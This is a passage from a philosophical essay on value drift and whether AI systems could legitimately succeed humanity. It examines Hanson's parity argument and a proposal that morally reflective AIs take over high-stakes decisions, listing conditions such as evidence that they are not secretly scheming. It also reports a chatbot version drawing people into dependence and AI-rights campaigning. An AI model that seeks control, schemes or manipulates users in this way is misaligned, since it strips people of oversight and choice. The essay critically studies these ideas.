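As another test, Armstrong suggested looking at where people with many different starting values end up. If ten trillion starting points lead to only a thousand end points, he argued, the process has more influence on the outcome than the values people began with. But good reasoning also leads people to agree. A class of children may begin with thirty guesses at the answer to a sum and finish with one without the teacher having corrupted them.

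A more promising approach is to ask what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that developers of AI systems that learn from people's moral preferences have to understand why those preferences shifted before they can decide which shifts to follow. Gandhi takes each pill for a million dollars, which is a good reason to swallow a pill but has no bearing on whether killing is wrong. The pill would weaken his reluctance to kill by the same amount whether or not killing is wrong, so the result is value drift even though he had a reason to take every pill. Abolitionists, by contrast, changed people's minds about slavery largely by showing them what it was like. In Armstrong's stages, values also change in response to thoughts about what matters, but by stage 4 the reasoning has gone wrong.

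In the forty-generation story, this would mean asking how each generation's values changed. Suppose the eighth generation stops visiting graves. If its members talked it over and decided there are better ways to honour the dead, that may be growth. If an implant designed to improve concentration also dulled their grief, the change is much closer to Gandhi's pill, even if everyone is pleased with the implant and nobody misses visiting the graves.

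This approach can't settle every case. A man who never cared for children may come to love his own baby after a few nights of holding it, without hearing any argument, and few people would call that corruption. Someone also has to judge which reasons are good, and the eighteenth-century objector would have been confident in his own judgment.

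## Slow value drift and the comparison with ordinary descendants

We acquired many of our values without being argued into them, much as a father comes to love his baby. Few people could say what convinced them to care more about romance, or less about their ancestors, than their great-great-grandparents did. If a change in values counts as growth only when good reasons cause it, much of the change that produced our values may have been drift. Robin Hanson thinks most of it was drift, and concludes that we shouldn't ask more of machines than we ask of our grandchildren.

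### The parity argument

Hanson's argument treats artificial and biological successors alike, so we can call it the parity argument:

1. Human values have changed greatly, and mostly not through reflection.
2. They will go on changing greatly even without AI.
3. We don't think we may stop our descendants from differing from us.
4. AI systems are our descendants too.
5. So we should not object if AI systems come to differ from us.

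The conclusion of the comparison with ordinary descendants is only that anyone who objects to strange artificial successors should also object to strange grandchildren. The comparison serves a different purpose from the argument from small steps, and it does not rely on consent, care or the size of the steps.

Hanson defended the first premise in a series of recorded debates, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. An ancient visitor to our world would find that people no longer worship the old gods, that family lineages mean little, and that the young talk back to their elders and put romance ahead of family duty. Hanson thinks such changes mostly follow changes in how people live and seldom result from arguments. Foragers who became farmers acquired farmers' values, and as we get richer we are partly returning to forager values, at least outside work.

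In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, Hanson argues that humans are culturally very malleable, that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that both will probably speed up. He concludes that our descendants would be "unaligned" with us, in that they would not share our goals, even if nobody ever built an AI.

Hanson supports the third premise by appealing to how we bring up children. We raise them to be like us but let them choose some of what they become, and our ancestors took the same risk with us. He defends the fourth in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. Because we want AIs to fit into our world,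 he argues, we are giving them our tendencies toward laughter, friendship, music and law, and they will pass these on to the AIs they build.

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) uses the comparison to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson paraphrases the book, nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Likewise, we can predict little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us.

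Hanson replies that this reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. We could divide the future into a small "us" and a large, altered "them", who will be stronger than us and whose wants we can't predict. By the same logic, they will kill us, so we should prevent all change. Hanson thinks an argument with that result must have gone wrong. He suspects that we can predict something about a mind from how it was trained, and he doubts that all our influence must come early. People might instead spend a long time watching how AIs behave and rewarding what they like.

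One reader agreed that we can predict more than the book allows. An animal with a crude sugar detector will respond to anything that triggers it, so a taste for sucralose is not very surprising. Another reader answered that this hardly explains poetry, chess or monasteries. If the second reader is right, human values are also hard to predict, which supports Hanson's comparison but gives little reassurance about either kind of descendant.

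### Which values have changed

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who debated Hanson, questioned whether human values have changed that much. She suggested that the values that change a lot are mostly means to other ends, and that more basic values, such as wanting to experience happiness, have changed little. For example, Grace likes broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to like other foods instead, but she would mind no longer having any food she enjoyed.

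Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that we don't know which of our own values are the core ones. A businessman may not know whether he wants profit so that people will like him or wants people to like him so that he can make a profit. We also care about things at many levels of generality. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if hip hop survived, the loss of hip hop if music survived, and the loss of music if people still enjoyed something complex and skilful that was rather like music. Hanson finds no principle for deciding where to stop.

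He is right that we can't say exactly where gradual change becomes unacceptable, but as with the heap of sand, that doesn't make every stopping place acceptable. Grace gave a clear case of an unacceptable outcome, a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows and nobody experiences anything. Hanson proposed avoiding this cheaply by adding an "experience" module to every AI. If customers cared whether their AI assistants were conscious, companies would want them to seem conscious, and he thought the easiest way to do that would be to make them conscious. Grace thought many people might prefer a cook or chauffeur who felt nothing.

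Hanson's proposal is weak here because nobody knows whether real experience is the most efficient way to produce the appearance of it. A system that has learned from human writing can describe joy fluently whether or not it feels any. The possibility that our successors would feel nothing also limits what history can show about value drift. Foragers, farmers and factory workers had very different values, and many people have changed religions, but all of them could feel pleasure and pain, so we have no example of a society that lost consciousness.

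Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks shifts in values have not been the main cause of long-run social change. For example, people mostly became less egalitarian and keener on slavery as a result of taking up farming, rather than the other way around. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it actually did.

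One counterexample is that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in southern China, though the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepts that chance differences between cultures can matter and last a long time, but he thinks technology matters more over the very long run.

Hanson could accept most of this, since he also thinks values follow circumstances. But it weakens the parity between the two kinds of successor. If human values mostly changed in response to new conditions, they weren't drifting freely, and Garfinkel doubts they would drift arbitrarily far without new technology. He thinks human biology strongly favours some values over others, and AI systems need not share that bias. On this view, human values will keep changing without AI, as premise 2 says, but probably not as far. The same worry applies to the forty-generation story once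 gene edits and artificial brains start to alter human biology.

Garfinkel does agree with Hanson that foragers had no control over what farming would lead to, so the common warning that we might "lose control of the future" with AI does not by itself distinguish AI from farming. But he treats whether the outcome will be worse as a separate question from whether we will have less freedom to choose it than earlier people had. He thinks the outcome could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the foragers'.

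### Would the Greeks approve of us?

Part of the first premise is that reflection caused little of the change in values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to think about them. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could explain to him why nobody is by nature another person's property, he might come to agree. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

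The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view when he debated Hanson. He thought that after the first shock, the average ancient Greek would welcome our long lives and good houses and would endorse most of our changes in attitude too. Someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical benefits might stop without much regret on learning that there weren't any. Hanson replied that people don't see their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as bargains of that kind.

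Even if we could bring Aristotle to the present and he came to like it after ten years, that wouldn't settle whether the ancient Greeks would approve of us on reflection, because he might only have got used to it. But Carlsmith's argument works either way. If the Greeks would approve of us on reflection, then past change was at least partly growth, and it gives us no reason to welcome change that isn't growth. If they would be horrified even after full reflection, we should expect to be horrified by our own distant descendants in the same way, and it is hard to see why that should reassure us.

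Hanson could say that we are at least glad the Greeks didn't prevent us from existing. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any being is glad that nobody arranged for someone with different values to exist in its place. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to fill the world with suffering, they would be glad too.

### How much we may shape those who come after

Most people would agree with premise 3 if it means that we may not force our adult children to think as we do. It would be monstrous for a mother to have a surgeon restore her grown daughter's faith. But parents also influence their children's values by choosing schools, telling stories and showing disappointment, and hardly anybody thinks that wrong. With AI systems, we usually have to decide whether to shape their values before there is anyone to force.

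In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. You divert it toward another button, which creates Bill, who believes in doing his moral duty. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed, so the problem can't be that you overrode someone's will. But you have chosen who will exist, which may call for humility, and Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about it.

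Hanson's tolerance has limits. Mowshowitz contrasted a grandchild who wastes an inheritance, which is merely sad, with one so terrible that you wish they had never been born. He asked Hanson how bad AIs would have to be before he wished we hadn't built them. Hanson said he would wish that if he would rather humanity had lived a while longer and then died out, though he finds such judgements very hard to make. He also said that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him.

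Hanson sets a further limit in his more recent posts. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he states parity most plainly, saying that we should accept changes in digital minds in "styles and degrees roughly similar to what bio-humans would have done" if there were no digital minds. But he also worries in that post that modern cultures are drifting away from what keeps them going. His main evidence is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually stop innovation. In *The End Of Culture* (2026) he wants to replace accidental cultural change with "deliberate steering", and to change people's values so that they care more about whether their culture survives and spreads.

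This fits badly with the advice to let our descendants choose what they become. Hanson can say that a culture that dies out has no descendants to tolerate, which is a good reason to care about survival. But if we may steer our descendants toward valuing survival, we need a further reason why we may not steer them toward valuing kindness or music. Elsewhere he hopes competition will steer them. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that capitalism could keep AI cultures adaptive if people neither loved nor hated AIs too much. One reader asked why humans would want that, since the obvious way for such a culture to adapt would be to do without humans.

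### Two senses of "descendant"

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers critics who say he is only using a metaphor when he calls AIs our descendants. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar later things that it causes to exist. A novel that leads other people to write similar novels has descendants. A pebble that knocks other pebbles in the direction it was going technically has them too, though that lineage soon ends. Advanced AIs would inherit much more from us and could carry it on indefinitely, so Hanson thinks they would be especially worthy descendants.

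Even if we grant Hanson his use of "descendant", the argument fails because it needs the word to mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. We believe that we should let our descendants differ from us because we are thinking of children and grandchildren. If "descendant" has its ordinary meaning, premise 3 is plausible, but premise 4 is false. If it has Hanson's technical meaning, premise 4 may be true, but premise 3 then covers pebbles, novels and computer viruses, and nobody thinks we owe a computer virus the freedom to change. Panickssery's llamas would probably count as the chimps' descendants too, if they had picked up enough chimp culture on the farm. Several readers of the post made the related point that many people care about having human descendants, and a wider definition doesn't give them a reason to care about whatever it adds.

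Hanson argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent toward descendants, even very different ones, and that fighting our own descendants would be an evolutionary mistake. This may be good advice for anyone who wants to spread their traits. But evolution also gave us a taste for sugar and a tendency to distrust strangers, and we don't think we must act on them.

Hanson's comparison with space travel has the same gap. He imagines people on Earth forbidding anyone to leave because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate. He says this would be foolish, since the people in space would also be our descendants, and that AIs are merely descendants who spread into a larger space of possible minds. We agree that the ban would be foolish because we picture the emigrants as people with families living somewhere new. If we learned that everyone who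 left would lose the ability to feel anything, many of us would want the ban.

A better version of premise 4 drops the word "descendant". In his *Quick takes* on AI, Matthew Barnett argues that even AIs without our preferences will probably be conscious and will share most of our social and moral concepts, because they learn from human data. He would give them some control of the future, as he would give some to human children who don't share his exact values. If AIs are conscious and think much as we do, this is a serious argument for treating them well and including them. But humans could owe AIs a share of the future and still object to being replaced by them, just as children must make room for an adopted younger brother but may object if he forces them out of the house.

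Hanson expects no such conflict. As Carlsmith reconstructs his position, AIs will be like us because companies will design them for roles humans used to fill, and laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for either claim. A machine can fit into an office without sharing its colleagues' values, and laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the power to enforce them. One reader defended Hanson by noting that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group. AIs may likewise have divided loyalties. That makes a united attack less likely, but humans could still lose out in a struggle among AIs.

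### Handing over as the old do to the young

The comparison with ordinary generations also appears in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a more cautious case for giving up control. The blogger Matthew Adelstein wrote it under that pen name, and the research organisation Forethought published it in June 2026. It proposes a future in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Humans would not have to die out, and might keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with everything beyond it.

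Bentham's Bulldog argues for the handover because AIs could be more virtuous than people, much better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. On this view, the AIs should think hard about ethics and change their minds, because every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably has too. If people kept control, they might neglect the suffering of enormous numbers of digital minds, much as most people now ignore the suffering of wild animals.

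The AIs would have to meet six conditions first:

- Strong evidence shows that they aren't secretly scheming.
- They are good at philosophy, sometimes hold moral views that people don't hold, and revise them when the evidence changes.
- They don't want to fix their present values permanently.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions people give them.
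- They have already made good decisions where less was at stake, for instance by running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog tries to make a handover to AIs less alarming by comparing it to generational change. Future generations eventually make nearly all of society's decisions, although nobody decides to hand them power. Most people accept this, even though they expect to disagree with the young about some things, and they would oppose any attempt to fix today's values in place. A gradual handover to AIs could happen in the same unforced way.

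The comparison with ordinary descendants, though attractive, conflicts with the six conditions. The young take over whether or not they are wise, and nobody examines them first. If power passes to AIs in the same way, nobody will apply the conditions, and if somebody does apply them, the handover looks more like a hospital hiring a surgeon than one generation succeeding another. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this and expects that even a slow handover would involve some definite decisions, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. That is probably right, but a manager who automates purchasing to stay in business makes no such decision, and after enough managers have done the same, a society may find it hard to refuse to hand over the remaining decisions.

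With ordinary descendants, each generation also takes over in turn. A girl born this year can expect to be among the people running things in 2070, and to make way for others later. If AIs took over permanently in 2050, today's decision-makers would lose little, because most of them would be retiring anyway, but the girl and her children would lose the turn that every generation before them had. So the handover would end the process that Bentham's Bulldog compares it to.

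People trust the young partly because they have watched them grow up, have similar minds, and know that the young will live with the results of their decisions. The six conditions are meant to replace that trust, so the case for handing over depends on whether anyone can check them. Intelligence and a record of running companies seem fairly easy to check, but skill at ethics is much harder. A chess program that improves wins more games, but we have no similar test of whether an ethical theory is right. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Bentham's Bulldog, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs could judge their own progress in philosophy as well as the plan requires.

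The essay's strongest argument is a dilemma. Either human values stay roughly the same for ages, which would take a frightening degree of control, or they change until the future is alien to us. If human values will become alien anyway, then having alien values is no special objection to thoughtful AIs, whose values would at least have changed for good reasons. This improves on Hanson's argument because it doesn't imply that all change is equally welcome.

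But this argument makes the choice look starker than it is. Human values could change a lot while people did their own reflecting, with AIs as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this option on the grounds that people would ignore the advice they most needed, just as many people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. That may be true, but it also means that the main benefit of the handover would come from decisions that humans would have refused to make, which makes it even less like parents letting their children get on with their lives.

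### Growing up first

Jan Kulveit had already given a reason to wait in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He remarks that most people want their children to inherit the future, and adds that humanity is not yet in a good position to decide about its own replacement. In his view, individual people could become much smarter and wiser, and societies have even more room to improve. He thinks a handover chosen by that wiser humanity would be very different from losing control through competition today.

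Kulveit also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some versions of the chatbot ChatGPT 4o got people to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights, and few would want that system to run the world. This is a problem for the second of the six conditions, because if professional philosophers rated an AI's arguments as better than any human's, the AI might be wiser than they are or only better at convincing them.

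Hanson is sceptical about waiting. He suspects that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any more, they would have learned very little, because we learn about most things by doing them. This is a fair objection to a pause for thought alone, but Kulveit wants people and institutions to improve, which also involves doing things. A century's wait would also take up only one ten-millionth of the billion years over which Hanson hopes our descendants will spread through the galaxies.

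Much of Kulveit's post is about why the comparison with children is catching on. People who build AI want to think of themselves as heroes, but they know their work might make humans obsolete or worse. Seeing AIs as our children relieves that tension, so the idea may spread whether or not it is true. This is a good reason to be suspicious of how comforting the idea feels, but not evidence that it is false. One reader pointed out that somebody could write a very similar post about why people believe AI is dangerous.

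### What the comparison establishes

An argument for worrying about AIs that also applies to human descendants may be mistaken, or it may be right about both. Hanson assumes that we will not worry much about human descendants, and infers that we shouldn't worry much about AIs. Carlsmith reasons in the other direction. Suppose that, without any AI, human values would drift until the world held nothing that we would find worthwhile, even after full reflection. Then anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to take more care over human values too.

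If the values of ordinary descendants could drift just as badly, that would be a good reason to try to limit their drift, but it would not make replacing humanity any less worrying. Similarly, someone who refuses to install a gas boiler because it might burn down the house may learn that the old wiring is just as dangerous. That is a good reason to call an electrician, but it doesn't make the boiler any safer.

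The parity argument holds only as an objection to people who fear artificial successors but take human ones for granted. They can't assume that a future without AI would be fine, because human ancestry would not make a cruel world good. An opponent of succession has to say what would be lost with humanity, and then ask whether it might also be lost in the ordinary course of history. But a defender of succession who shows that the two futures are alike still has to show that they are acceptable, since both could be equally bad.

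We can take more care without holding our descendants to our present opinions. Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, such as Aristotle coming to reject slavery. The forty generations could leave that room by arguing with their children and keeping good records of what earlier people loved and why. They would also have to avoid steps that their children could not reverse.

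## Whose standpoint should judge the change

Records of what earlier people loved only help if later people care about them, and by the fortieth generation perhaps nobody will. So whether a gradual replacement of humanity has gone well may depend on whose standpoint we judge it from. The people at the start (the initial standpoint) might be appalled by the final world, while the people living in it (the final standpoint) think it splendid and those in between (the intermediate standpoint) see something in both views. Philosophers also consider an idealized standpoint, which is how the people at the start would judge the change if they were fully informed and had thought it through. Each standpoint seems to be the right one to rely on in some cases and a terrible one in others.

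### The Russian who didn't trust his older self

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a sympathetic example of someone who wants a change in himself judged from the initial standpoint. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he does lose them, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

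Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may ignore his begging, but only because addiction clouds his judgement. The husband's judgement is not clouded, yet Parfit suggests that the wife may reasonably still feel bound. She made her promise to the young man she married. The cynical landowner is at most that man's later self, and he cannot release her, just as no one can release us from a promise to someone who has died.

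If the first of our forty generations feared that its descendants would stop caring about kindness, it might want to bind them in the same way. Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, explains why this is harder to justify than it looks. Parfit holds that a promise binds only the self who makes it. But if the landowner counts as a different self, the young man had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed a lot in twenty years too, so her younger self's promise and wedding vows may no longer bind her.

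The point about the vows is partly a joke, but the point about the inheritance applies fully to generations, since nobody doubts that later generations are different people. Parfit remarks that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. The people who start the change therefore have the least authority over the descendants who differ from them most, who are also the ones they have most reason to fear. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that a later self has a right to an "open present", meaning that her earlier self must leave her free to pursue her own principles, whatever they turn out to be. Under that rule, the first generation could protect its descendants' ability to choose, but it couldn't choose for them.

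Like Gandhi's fence, the promise would protect bad values as well as good ones. If another heir planned to evict the peasants and made his wife promise to ignore him if he grew kinder with age, hardly anyone would tell her to keep that promise. So our judgments in these stories seem to depend on what happens to the peasants.

### Preferring what we already have

The starters may also favour their world simply because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep their service and 5.7 percent chose the other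 group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58.3 percent chose to keep their service and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks for status quo bias. When someone says that raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. Someone who thinks both would be bad is claiming that the present amount is better than anything near it. Few points on a long scale can be like that, so we need a reason to believe the present amount is one of them.

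Bostrom and Ord apply this to the length of human life. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but it also said it wouldn't want lives to get shorter and didn't regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both changes would make things worse, it should give a reason. Sometimes there is one. For example, evolution has probably produced a good ratio of heart size to body size, and making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, cars and buildings without any obvious benefit.

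They also have a version of the test for people who would accept a better world but fear the burdens or risks of getting there. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by exactly enough to make up for the damage. Surely we should use the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and if we do nothing we will all become cleverer than anyone was before. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. So it seems that the extra intelligence is good, and that the therapy would have been worth having without the poison.

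This is a strong argument against anyone who opposes all enhancement. Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and a cautious majority might easily have voted to stay as they were. The initial standpoint would have been an especially poor guide in this case.

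The test does much less to support the replacement of humanity. Most people who dislike the idea of bodies with more artificial parts would also be sorry to lose pacemakers and artificial hips. They should probably admit that the present amount of artificial tissue isn't ideal, and that a bit more might be better. But they can still think 100 percent would be dreadful, because the best amount could be anywhere in between, so the test gives them hardly any reason to accept full replacement. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point.

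In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord describe a long series in which the water is poisoned again and again. Each time, people use the therapy to offset the damage and then recover from the poison, until average intelligence is far higher than today's. Bostrom and Ord ask at which point it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or prevent the recovery. The series may well end somewhere good, but as with the self-torturer, being unable to name a bad step is no evidence that it does.

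### Being glad afterwards

It may seem that the people in the final world should judge the whole change, since they know what it is like to live there and the people at the start can only guess. We also tend to think that our later concerns count now. A woman of thirty who feels nothing for herself at seventy still has a reason to save for a pension. Parfit thought that theories that base all reasons on present desires couldn't explain this, and Yonatan Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that later reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now.

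Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works on the paper, so she concludes she should work. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old who wants a baby can reason the same way. If she has the baby, she will love it dearly and never wish she had waited, although waiting would give her a much better chance of an education and of being a good mother. She is right that she would be glad she did it, but she should still wait.

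The girl can later be glad she had the child without being mistaken or fooling herself, as the fox does about the grapes, and she can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited. Harman explains this by arguing that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love. Once the child exists, its mother has good reason to prefer the history that includes it. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she can't rely on her later self's reason. This is a problem for anyone who uses the successors' approval to defend the steps that produced them, because that approval could be completely reasonable and still give the people who start the change no reason to act.

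The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would have a different child in her twenties and couldn't imagine life without him. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help. Harman describes Mary, a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off, but she would adore it and be far gladder to have had it than she could ever be to have prudently stopped at four.

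Being glad is still good evidence in some cases. Harman will be glad she finished the paper instead of seeing the film because finishing it really is better. She says gladness stops being good evidence when it is unreasonable, based on misleading information, or caused by attachment to someone or by being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The fortieth generation's approval would very probably have the last two causes, since its members would love one another and find it hard to see themselves in the humans who might have lived instead. Their testimony would be worth more if they could point to something the starters could also appreciate, such as never having been in chronic pain.

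*Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) explains why such people might approve even of terrible things in their past. R. Jay Wallace calls the mechanism the "affirmation dynamic". If we are deeply attached to a person or a project, we are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for them to exist. The young mother can't wholly regret her decision to conceive, because without it her child wouldn't exist. Bernard Williams made a similar point about a version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint and, because he succeeds, can't wish he had stayed. Williams thought this might justify the decision after the fact. Wallace agrees that neither the mother nor the painter can regret what they did, but denies that this makes their decisions right.

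Wallace argues that the same mechanism commits people whose lives are built around expensive pursuits to affirming the unjust conditions that made those pursuits possible. He calls this the bourgeois predicament. The mechanism may also commit us to affirming wars and massacres, since the people we love would not have been born if history had gone much differently. Wallace thinks this conclusion amounts to a modest form of nihilism.

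If he is right, we can't judge from successors' approval whether they replaced humanity honestly. Suppose that in one history loving parents bring about the final world over a thousand years, and in another an army sterilises everyone who objects. If the same beings exist at the end of both, they can't wholeheartedly regret either history. Nearly any successor will endorse the process that made it, including, as Carlsmith observed, a successor that wants to fill the world with suffering.

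The problem already arises in public policy. Under one popular rule, a "nudge", which steers people's choices without forcing them, is legitimate if the people nudged approve of it afterwards. In a paper on nudging, Richard Pettigrew discusses an objection by Laurie Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, so they may approve only because the nudge has changed them.

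### People in the middle

People who live through the change have an advantage over everyone else in judging it, because they can compare the old way of life with the new one while both survive, though in practice they may never make the comparison.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* argues that standard decision theory suits medium-sized decisions but breaks down for very small and very big ones. *Big Decisions* compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. Big decisions, such as emigrating or having a child, transform the person who makes them. Someone who "opts" makes such a decision consciously, knowing that they can't take it back, and is likely to go on thinking about the life they turned down.

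Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "drifting" for avoiding a life-changing decision by making small moves instead. For example, a man takes a job in a distant city for six months. He renews the lease because moving is a nuisance, then buys a sofa, then stops flying home at Christmas because the fares are high. Twenty years later he has emigrated without ever deciding to. He judged every move sensibly, but only as a question of rent, furniture or air fares. A society could drift into replacing itself in the same way, and if we asked its middle generations whether they approved, they would mostly be judging the small changes rather than the replacement.

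Some people change their lives gradually but deliberately. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully hold. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music is worth loving, though it still puts her to sleep. She can't give the music lover's reason for listening because she doesn't yet feel its force. But if she were there only for the marks, she wouldn't be trying to appreciate music. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one she knows to be a rough, temporary version of the reason she hopes to have later.

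A middle generation that thought there was something good in its successors' way of life, and was working to understand it, would be aspiring to that way of life rather than drifting into it. Its judgement would deserve respect because it would at least concern where the changes were going. But a cult recruit who trusts that the leader's wisdom will become clear in time acts on the same kind of reason. A music student is safer because many people already love music, and she can check her progress against theirs and quit if she finds nothing in it. Nobody in the tenth generation could meet anyone who already had the values of the fortieth, and some of the changes could not be undone.

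Paul's work raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can judge such a change before it happens. As Oxford University Press (2021) summarises it, there may be no satisfactory reasons for making transformative choices, such as becoming a parent, if we accept some common assumptions of decision theory. To choose rationally, people are supposed to estimate how good each outcome would be for them. A childless person can't do this, because they don't know what being a parent is like and because it may change what they care about. They could consult statistics on how happy parents are, but Paul thinks that would mean handing over an intimate decision to other people's preferences. The first society to replace itself would have no such statistics, even if it were willing to rely on them.

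### Adding up the standpoints

If no single standpoint can be trusted, perhaps we should combine them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to a company whose members are their past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. Each self scores the possible outcomes. The present self then weights each score according to which self gave it and picks the option with the highest total.

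Pettigrew developed this for individuals, but we can try it on a society. Suppose that people at the start, middle and end of the change each give two worlds a score out of ten.

| World | Initial | Intermediate | Final | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 6 | 1 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Transformed | 2 | 6 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The first set of weights gives the unchanged world 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.8, so it wins easily. If we swap the weights of the initial and final generations, the transformed world wins by a larger margin. The middle generation is indifferent, so its weight doesn't affect which world wins. The initial generation prefers the unchanged world by 7 points, and the final generation prefers the transformed one by 8. The unchanged world therefore wins only if the initial generation's weight is more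 than 8/7 of the final generation's. With equal weights, the transformed world wins narrowly, by 5.7 to 5.3.

The result now depends on the weights. Pettigrew argues that equal weights could alienate people from their own decisions, so he denies that rationality requires them, even though they may seem the fairest. He finds hardly any rational rules for setting the weights. Instead he offers considerations that people might reasonably use, all based on Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. Selves can be connected by sacrifices one made for the other, by shared memories and beliefs, or by shared values.

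Sacrifice could give the people who start the change some influence even over later people who no longer agree with them. Pettigrew's example is Roshni, whose late grandmother did hard manual work to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but her grandmother wanted her to go. Few people would blame Roshni if she went for her grandmother's sake. A later generation could likewise continue something it found only mildly worthwhile because earlier people had sacrificed a great deal for it.

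Shared values have a much larger effect, as the example of Aneri shows. She is choosing between conservation work and the police. She would score conservation work 6 at every stage of her life. She now scores police work 2, as she always has, but the job would change her values until she scored it 18. If she gives her future self a weight of more than a quarter, police work gets the higher overall score. Pettigrew worries that, by this reasoning, someone in an oppressive society should learn to love the oppression instead of fighting it, provided that they would come to love it enough. His remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from our own.

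Weighting each generation's judgment by how much it shares the first generation's values comes close to letting the first generation alone judge the replacement of humanity. If the fortieth generation cares about almost nothing that the first cared about, its judgment counts for almost nothing, however highly it rates its own world. Without the weighting, the first generation could justify any future by filling it with beings who adored it.

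The table also assumes that people can score a world in which they never exist. It shows the final generation giving the unchanged world 1 point, but those people will exist only if the world changes. Under Pettigrew's method, only the people who live in a world can score it. He illustrates this with a restaurant that offers two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet for dessert and comes with a pill that makes you love both sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but ice cream more. The second serves chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes you hate both, but ice cream slightly less. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever menu you choose, but you should obviously choose the first, because you will eat something you love instead of something you hate.

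The later people in an unchanged world would be ordinary humans, and they might like it as much as the starters do. If those in the middle rated it 6 and those at the end rated it 9, the unchanged world would score 8.4 and the transformed world 7.0, under the same weights that had favoured the transformed world.

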